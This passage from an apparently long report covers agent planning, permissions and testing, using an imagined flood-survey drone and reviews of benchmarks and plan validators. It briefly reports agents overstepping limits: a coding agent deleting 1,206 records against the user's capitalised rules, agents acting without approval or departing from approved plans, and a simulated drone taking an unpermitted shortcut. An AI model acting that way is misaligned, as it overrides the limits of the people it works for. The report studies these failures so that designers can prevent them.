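where Cₜ holds the completed steps and Uₜ the pending ones. Every revision must leave the completed steps unchanged, so Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ when the planner revises. The user can rewrite a pending step, type a correction or circle something on a screenshot, and the agent then proposes a new version for approval. It also displays the constraints it has inferred, which gives the user a chance to spot a missing one.

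The researchers selected 38 tasks that another agent had failed. PLOVER on its own fell short on 26. When a person corrected it about twice per task, 23 of those 26 improved, and 17 of the 23 succeeded completely. The person was the paper's first author, who knew the system very well, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary user would achieve. Some tasks might also have gone better on a second attempt without help.

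Approving a plan is useful only if the agent follows it. Departures from the plan or the expected course of work made up 11.5% of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected. The harness should compare each action with the approved step and stop if they differ.

Developers also set rules on individual actions. Many agents must ask before they run certain commands or touch a sensitive system. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay on oversight, objects that people authorise a whole task, while these controls ask them to approve single operations. A user can approve dozens of reasonable steps without seeing where they lead. In one of the essay's examples, an investor wrote his limits in capital letters, but a coding agent still deleted 1,206 records on the ninth day. An approval request should therefore give the expected result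 of the whole plan as well as the next step. For example, "Fly two kilometres east, which means missing D and landing with 22% battery?" is much easier to judge than "Fly two kilometres east?"

In Mittal and colleagues' study, users who had experienced a failure most often proposed rewording their instructions, which made up 36% of their longer-term remedies. Rewording is the right fix when the agent misunderstood an instruction, but it won't help if the next summary omits the rule.

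### Purpose or letter?

Recording a purpose helps a planner adapt, which is much of the reason to do it. But respecting the user's authority seems to require an agent that does only what the user said.

A strictly literal agent serves people badly. It photographs a collapsed bridge because the request named five bridges, and it may do more than the user wanted, since "clean up" can literally cover permanent deletion. People also don't always want strictness. In DelegationBench's twelve pairs about scope, removing the request for an action cut the models' rate of acting by 78 to 100 percentage points. But in eight of the twelve cases, most of the student annotators thought the agent should act even without the request.

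On the other hand, an agent can use a purpose to justify almost any action. Directing the road crew, borrowing the engineer's password to collect a helicopter picture and flying over the evacuee camp would all help her choose a road. An agent that searches through many such ideas is also likely to settle on one whose value it has overestimated, for the same reason that the best-scoring of many plans tends to turn out worse than its score. And the user can't supervise an agent whose permissions depend on reasoning that nobody has seen.

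An agent that oversteps can bother people even when it does no harm. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They objected when it acted without showing them first, even if they rated the result a success. They most wanted to give approval when it sent an email to a professor, at 4.65 out of 5. Having it check which assignment to submit had higher stakes but didn't reduce their trust in the same way, perhaps because they could verify the answer.

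These students wanted more control than DelegationBench's annotators did, probably in part because they had watched an agent act in their name, while the annotators were judging short descriptions. Both groups were small and came from computing courses, so neither result establishes how much freedom people in general would allow an agent.

The two principles conflict less if purpose can only narrow what the agent does. The agent can use the purpose to choose among permitted actions, skip a useless one, or notice that a permitted action would defeat the point of the request. It can't use the purpose to add to the set P, which only an authorized person can do.

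| Situation | What the purpose suggests | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| C has collapsed | Its picture is useless | Skip it, if the user allows skipping |
| "Clean up generated files" | The user wants a tidy folder | Use the Trash, which is enough |
| A road crew could inspect E | Send them | Ask whoever directs the crew |
| People are stranded on a roof | The county would want to know | Report it at once, and ask whether to stay |

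An agent that asks first loses time, and sometimes an opportunity, when nobody answers. The remedy is to grant it more authority beforehand. The email task suggests letting the agent do small things freely if it can undo them and nobody else will see them. But an agent may misjudge who will see something, and telling DelegationBench's models that other people would see the result hardly changed how often they acted. It is safer to name the visible actions, such as sending, posting, buying and deleting. The county's table of permitted changes does this for the flight plan, and the instruction below extends it to the agent's other tools.

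### A vague request, rewritten

Someone in a hurry might tell the agent, "Get photos of the flooded bridges this afternoon, and try not to bother the herons." The agent would have to guess which bridges matter, how much disturbance is too much, when to stop and whom it may contact. A full instruction could read:

> Photograph bridges A to E from the air this afternoon. The county engineer will use the pictures to choose at 17:00 which road to reopen. If she chooses sooner, come home. A bridge no longer needs a picture if she already knows whether it is usable, if the road beyond it is impassable, or if someone else has sent her a picture of the whole deck taken since the flood. If you are unsure, ask her. If you can't photograph them all, count A as 40 points, B as 25, C as 35, D as 30 and E as 20. Subtract 2 points for each minute below 60 metres over the heron colony, and 10 points if you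 make more than one low pass. Choose the plan with the highest total. A picture counts only if it shows the deck clearly. Land at the base by 16:00 with at least 20% battery. Never plan to use that reserve. If a fault uses it anyway, go to the nearest agreed emergency site. You may reorder the bridges, change your route north of the river and skip a bridge that no longer needs a picture. Tell the engineer if you swap one bridge for another, or if you will miss an appointment with a road crew, and then go ahead. Ask the duty officer before you fly south of the river or take on another task. Ask the air controller before you plan to land after 16:00 or anywhere except the base. If nobody replies, keep to the best plan that needs no approval. Use the radio and email only to report on this survey and to ask these questions. Don't give orders to road crews, log in as anyone else, post pictures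 publicly or delete any files. If you see people in danger, report it to the duty officer at once and ask whether to stay. Other people may send you information about bridges, weather or danger, but they can't change your permissions. Only the duty officer can do that, except that the air controller decides on landings. Before each leg, write down the time and battery charge you expect on landing, and any approval the leg needs.

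The first two paragraphs let the agent adapt when a bridge collapses or a helicopter crew arrives first. The third replaces "try not to bother the herons" with a rate and a definition of flying low. The county may still find that its point values are wrong when it sees actual plans. The ReSHAPE test examined this problem.

Most of the rest concerns authority, and the county shouldn't rely entirely on how the agent interprets it. The flight controller can refuse a route that crosses the river or uses the reserve until the right person enters an approval. The harness can limit which addresses the agent may write to, withhold the tool for deleting files, and attach the exact text of the full instruction to every summary. The duty officer also needs a control that brings the drone home without going through the language model.

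The instruction takes much longer to write than the original sentence, but only part of it changes from one flight to the next. The county can keep the permissions and safety limits as standing instructions and write a new purpose, list of bridges and set of values for each survey.

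## Testing a specification before relying on it

On a calm day, with enough battery for all five bridges and one eight-minute pass over the heron colony, a planner scores 150 − 16 = 134 points using either the full flood survey instruction or a short version that contains only its numbers. Those numbers are the five point values, the penalties for disturbing the herons, the 16:00 landing and the 20% battery reserve. A county that tested both versions only in these conditions would see no reason to write the longer one.

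The versions lead to different flights only when something goes wrong, so the county has to test them by causing problems deliberately, which it can do in simulation before the first flight.

### Six disruptions to try

- *A lost resource.* Wind leaves the drone with range for only three bridges.
- *A goal made pointless.* Bridge C has collapsed.
- *A goal already achieved.* A helicopter crew sends the engineer a picture of D.
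- *New information.* A second evacuee camp has opened, this one north of the river, under the drone's low route to B.
- *An earlier deadline.* The engineer now has to choose a road at 15:00.
- *A tempting shortcut.* Cutting across south of the river would save enough battery for a fourth picture.

For each disruption, the tester writes down what an acceptable response would be, starts the planner on the original task, introduces the disruption partway through and saves the revised plan. Writing the response down first helps because almost any plan can look reasonable once the tester has seen it. If the planner is a language-model agent, the tester needs to run each disruption several times, since the same text can lead it to different plans.

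A test can miss a fault if the disruption is badly chosen. If the drone can reach all five bridges, a useless picture of C wastes only a few minutes and the engineer still gets the other four. The test should therefore keep resources tight. The disruption also has to affect the current plan, so a helicopter picture of A won't expose the fault if the drone wasn't going to A.

The task should also remain solvable, so that a failure points to the planner or its specification. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that solved problems by combining functions from a set of more than 4,000, some of which stopped working partway through. Another solution always existed, but the agents struggled to find a backup plan and carry it out.

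### Five verdicts for each run

| Verdict | Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals met | Does the revised plan meet the stated goals as well as the new situation allows? | A program |
| Purpose served | Will the result still help the person it is for? | Someone who knows the purpose |
| Limits kept | Does the plan respect every hard limit, including any the user would insist on but never wrote down? | A program for the written limits, a person for the rest |
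| Actions permitted | Has the user allowed every action in the plan? | A program, if the permissions are precise enough |
| Unnecessary changes avoided | Was each change needed because of the disruption? | A program can list the changes, but a person may have to judge them |

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) has useful questions for the last verdict: what triggered the new plan, whether that was a good reason to revise, and whether the new plan is a necessary and efficient correction. None of these can be answered from plan distance, which counts the changed steps. Planners make many changes when allowed to. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) cites a travel test in which planning from scratch changed six to nine entries in an itinerary, while repairing the plan changed one or two.

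According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), most public leaderboards still rank agents by a single outcome score. In tests on 115 office tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that instructions to confirm actions before taking them reduced violations of the user's authority by 52% to 71% for three models, but lowered goal completion by 13 to 17 points. A team that measured only completed goals would see the drop in completion but not the reduction in violations, and would remove the instructions.

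### A constructed test of the flood survey

The results below are worked out by hand for an imaginary planner that follows its specification exactly. All six runs include the wind, and each other disruption is added to it separately. The drone can't send its pictures until it lands.

With the wind alone, both versions lead to B, C, D. This scores 90 points, one more than A, C, D, which disturbs the herons. The table shows which versions pass each verdict.

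| Disruption | Goals | Purpose | Limits | Actions | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind only | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| C has collapsed | Both | Full only | Both | Both | Both |
| Helicopter picture of D | Both | Full only | Both | Both | Short only |
| New camp | Both | Both | Neither | Both | Both |
| Earlier deadline | Both | Neither | Both | Both | Both |
| Shortcut | Both | Both | Both | Full only | Both |

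Both versions meet their stated goals every time, but the short version gets through only one disruption without a failure, while the full version gets through three. Averaging all the verdicts obscures this difference. The short version scores 25 out of 30 (83%) and the full version 27 out of 30 (90%), so both specifications look good and nearly equal.

Each failure points to something the county can correct:

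| Disruption | Version | What the drone does | Fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C has collapsed | Short | Photographs C anyway | A picture earns points even if nobody needs it | Name the engineer and her decision, and list what makes a picture unnecessary |
| Helicopter picture of D | Short | Photographs D again | As above | As above |
| Helicopter picture of D | Full | Switches to A, B, C but flies it in reverse, and misses a road crew waiting at B | The planner loses nothing by missing an appointment | Charge 10 points for missing a crew |
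| New camp | Both | Flies low over the tents | Nobody considered people under the route | Require approval to fly low over anything missing from the maps the county checked |
| Earlier deadline | Both | Lands at 15:40 with three pictures | The deadline covers the landing but not the delivery of the pictures | Count a picture only if it reaches the engineer before she chooses |
| Shortcut | Short | Crosses the river and photographs A, B, C and D | The permissions are missing | State which routes need approval |

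Under the full instruction, the drone should come home if the engineer chooses early. That saves battery, but it doesn't get the pictures to her in time. Suppose the drone can photograph only two bridges and still land before 15:00. With the correction, it photographs C and D, worth 65 points.

The county should rerun all six disruptions after each correction, because a new rule can make the drone fail a run it used to pass. If the county's maps are old, for example, the rule about unfamiliar ground could make the drone ask about every new wall of sandbags. The county should also save a few other disruptions for a final test, because a specification corrected on six cases may work only for those six.

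### What a plan validator can check

A validator checks whether a finished plan works for a given task description. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the standard validator for PDDL, which had already checked several thousand plans from a planning competition. VAL steps through the plan to check that every action can run and that the final state meets the goal.

VAL also checks conditions that must hold throughout an action. This can be difficult when a quantity changes continuously. One of the paper's examples is

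t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for every t between 0 and 3

The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end but −1 at t = 1, so checking only the endpoints would miss the violation. Similarly, a solar-powered lander can have enough charge at the start and end of an activity but too little in between. Howey and colleagues used VAL to look for such dips in plans for the Beagle 2 Mars lander.

If a plan fails, VAL reports what would have to be true for the plan to work. The tool's web page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, gives an example in which Bob can review a book if he has it open or if it isn't worth reading. Bob has the book, but it is closed. VAL suggests making it true that the book is open, or false that it is worth reading. Either change would satisfy the condition, and a person has to judge which one makes sense.

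When a condition is too complicated for VAL to verify, an option listed on the same page lets it assume the condition holds and continue. Someone then has to check those assumptions before treating the plan as valid.

VAL could contain mistakes. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a validator whose checking procedure is mathematically proven correct. The validator agreed with VAL on every test case and never took more than a second. But it covers a smaller part of PDDL than VAL does, and its list of supported features doesn't include the preferences and constraints in the flood survey.

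VAL can check the survey's landing time, reserve and score, as well as the river boundary if somebody has encoded it. But it would accept the short version's picture of the collapsed bridge. With the full version, it can use `(settled C)` but cannot determine whether the engineer really knows about C. Howey and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are too political, ambiguous or changeable for any planning language to express, and leave those to human planners.

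### Searching for plans the user would reject

Running a planner shows only the plan it chose. A tester can also search for plans that satisfy the specification but break a rule the user cares about.

*Automated Testing of Planning Models* describes how Havelund, Groce and colleagues tested a planner's model of its task at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The usual method there was to generate about 100 plans and inspect them by hand. The team instead translated the model into the language of Spin, a program that systematically searches a system's possible behaviours and can cover billions of plans.

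In their small example, a rover has to drill, analyse the soil and send the results. They used Spin to search for any plan that ended in a transmission, and it found one that transmitted before drilling, because the model did not require the data store to contain anything. They added that requirement and searched again.

This time Spin found no plan at all. The battery began at 75 units and the rover could add 25, while drilling used 70 and transmission 30. That left nothing, and the model required at least 10 to remain. The first fault had let in a bad plan, and this one ruled out every good plan. Havelund and colleagues raised the starting charge to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110, after which Spin found a plan that drilled, charged and then transmitted. (On a real rover, somebody would also have to check that the battery could hold that much.)

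The search has to include the goal, or it may return false alarms. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, give the example of a microwave oven that goes into an error state if someone starts it with the door open. A search for errors alone finds that action. But it doesn't heat the food, so a planner whose goal is hot food would close the door first. If p is the safety rule and g the goal, they ask the search program to disprove

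¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

where F means "at some point". Any counterexample both breaks the rule and reaches the goal. They also stop the search once the goal is met, since a planner would stop there.

Their method ignores plans with needless steps, which is suitable for planners that never produce such plans. STRIPS produced some, including one with a pointless climb onto a box, so tests of similar planners should include them.

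For soft goals, the search also needs to consider the score. Staying at base satisfies every hard limit in the flood survey, but the planner would choose it only if nothing better were available. The search therefore needs to check whether the best plan that breaks a rule scores higher than the best plan that keeps it. In the shortcut run, the flight across the river scores 114 points under the short version and the best permitted flight scores 90, so the wrong plan wins by 24 points.

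The opposite search starts from plans the user would like. The engineer might say that four pictures at 16:05 would be better than three at 16:00. The county can write out that flight and give it to VAL, which will report that it breaks the landing deadline. The county can then check the deadline's recorded purpose to determine whether it can be a soft goal.

A few such plans can reveal a fault but not how common it is. Recall and precision can measure that if something can judge every plan as the user would.

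### Benchmarks that change the task midway

Oh, Kim and Oh (2025), in *Flex-TravelPlanner*, took 120 travel requests and gave each to two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, in different ways. Sometimes a model got every constraint at once. In other cases it made a plan and then received one or two more constraints. The table gives the share of plans that stayed within budget:

| When the budget came | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
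|---|---|---|
| With everything else | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First, with one other constraint added later | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Last | 0.63 | 0.67 |

(The paper's text gives 0.52 instead of 0.45 for Llama when the budget came first.) The models were better at fitting an existing plan to a new budget than at keeping to an old budget while changing something else.

A second experiment used 134 requests in which the budget was too small to satisfy a preference added later, such as visiting highly rated restaurants "if possible". The right response was to give up the preference. GPT-4o exceeded the budget in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%.

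Oh and colleagues conclude that performance on fixed tasks is a poor predictor of how well a model revises a plan. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two models, both old by the standards of 2026. GPT-4o clearly outperformed Llama when given all the constraints at once, but the two were about level when one constraint came later. The priority result is more useful to the county because it shows a specific failure to test for. The researchers added constraints but never changed or removed one, so the experiments don't show how models handle goals that become pointless. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) uses 1,185 cases of the same kind but scores only the last plan, which would hide a bad revision that a later one corrected.

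*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task in the main test had about 20 hidden facts about the house and 22 hidden preferences. For instance, there might be no iron, or the user might dislike tools that get very hot. The model learned of a constraint only by proposing a plan that broke it, and then had to revise. A run ended when a plan met every constraint, when the model ran out of turns, or when it went two turns without breaking a new constraint.

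Other language models scored each plan from 1 to 5 on whether its tools were available, whether it was physically plausible, whether it would work and whether it was safe. A run counted as accurate if the final plan met every constraint and averaged at least 4 on all four scores.

| Model | Met every constraint | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.58% | 67.75% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.34% | 61.89% |
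| GPT-5-Nano | 67.75% | 42.35% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.21% | 34.53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.71% | 29.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.35% | 14.38% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro was the best of the ten models at meeting constraints, but nearly two thirds of its runs failed overall. GPT-5-Nano met constraints far less often but was more accurate. Someone who chose a model by its constraint score alone would therefore pick one that often fails the task.

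Forgetting explains only part of this. When the researchers repeated every known constraint at each turn, the share of runs in which models met all the constraints typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but accuracy rose by less than three points for three of the four models tested. Telling models which quality scores were too low raised accuracy by about ten points, but it also caused them to break constraints they had previously met, and the share of plans that met every constraint fell by roughly 20 to 40 points. This is a good reason to recheck every verdict after each revision.

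The most accurate models also uncovered the most constraints per turn. They could do this safely because a bad proposal had no consequences. A drone can't learn about a camp by flying low over it, so Liu and colleagues' results apply best to agents that show their plans before acting. Nobody carried out the household plans, and the tasks never changed. Neither benchmark covers a goal that no longer serves its purpose or a shortcut the user hasn't allowed, so the county has to write tests for those cases itself.

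### What simulated users can establish

Testers often have a language model play the user, because real people are slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for how closely its behaviour and ratings resembled those of the people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

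The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake instead of objecting. This made the tasks easier and raised the agents' success rates. They were also generous judges, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. (The people were playing assigned customers, so even they may have been more patient than someone with a real flight to change.)

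*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, so if two specifications are tested with different simulators, a smaller difference between their results may be due to the simulators alone. Simulated users were also worse substitutes for some groups of real users, especially speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

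Tests using a simulated user with a written list of preferences can show that a specification contradicts that list, across thousands of disruptions, but they can't show that the list is complete. If the county writes the specification and a simulated engineer's preferences from the same notes, and both omit the new camp, the simulated engineer won't object to a flight over it.

The real engineer should therefore see some of the revised plans, prioritizing those that score well but differ most from plans she has already approved. These are the most likely to involve something nobody wrote down.
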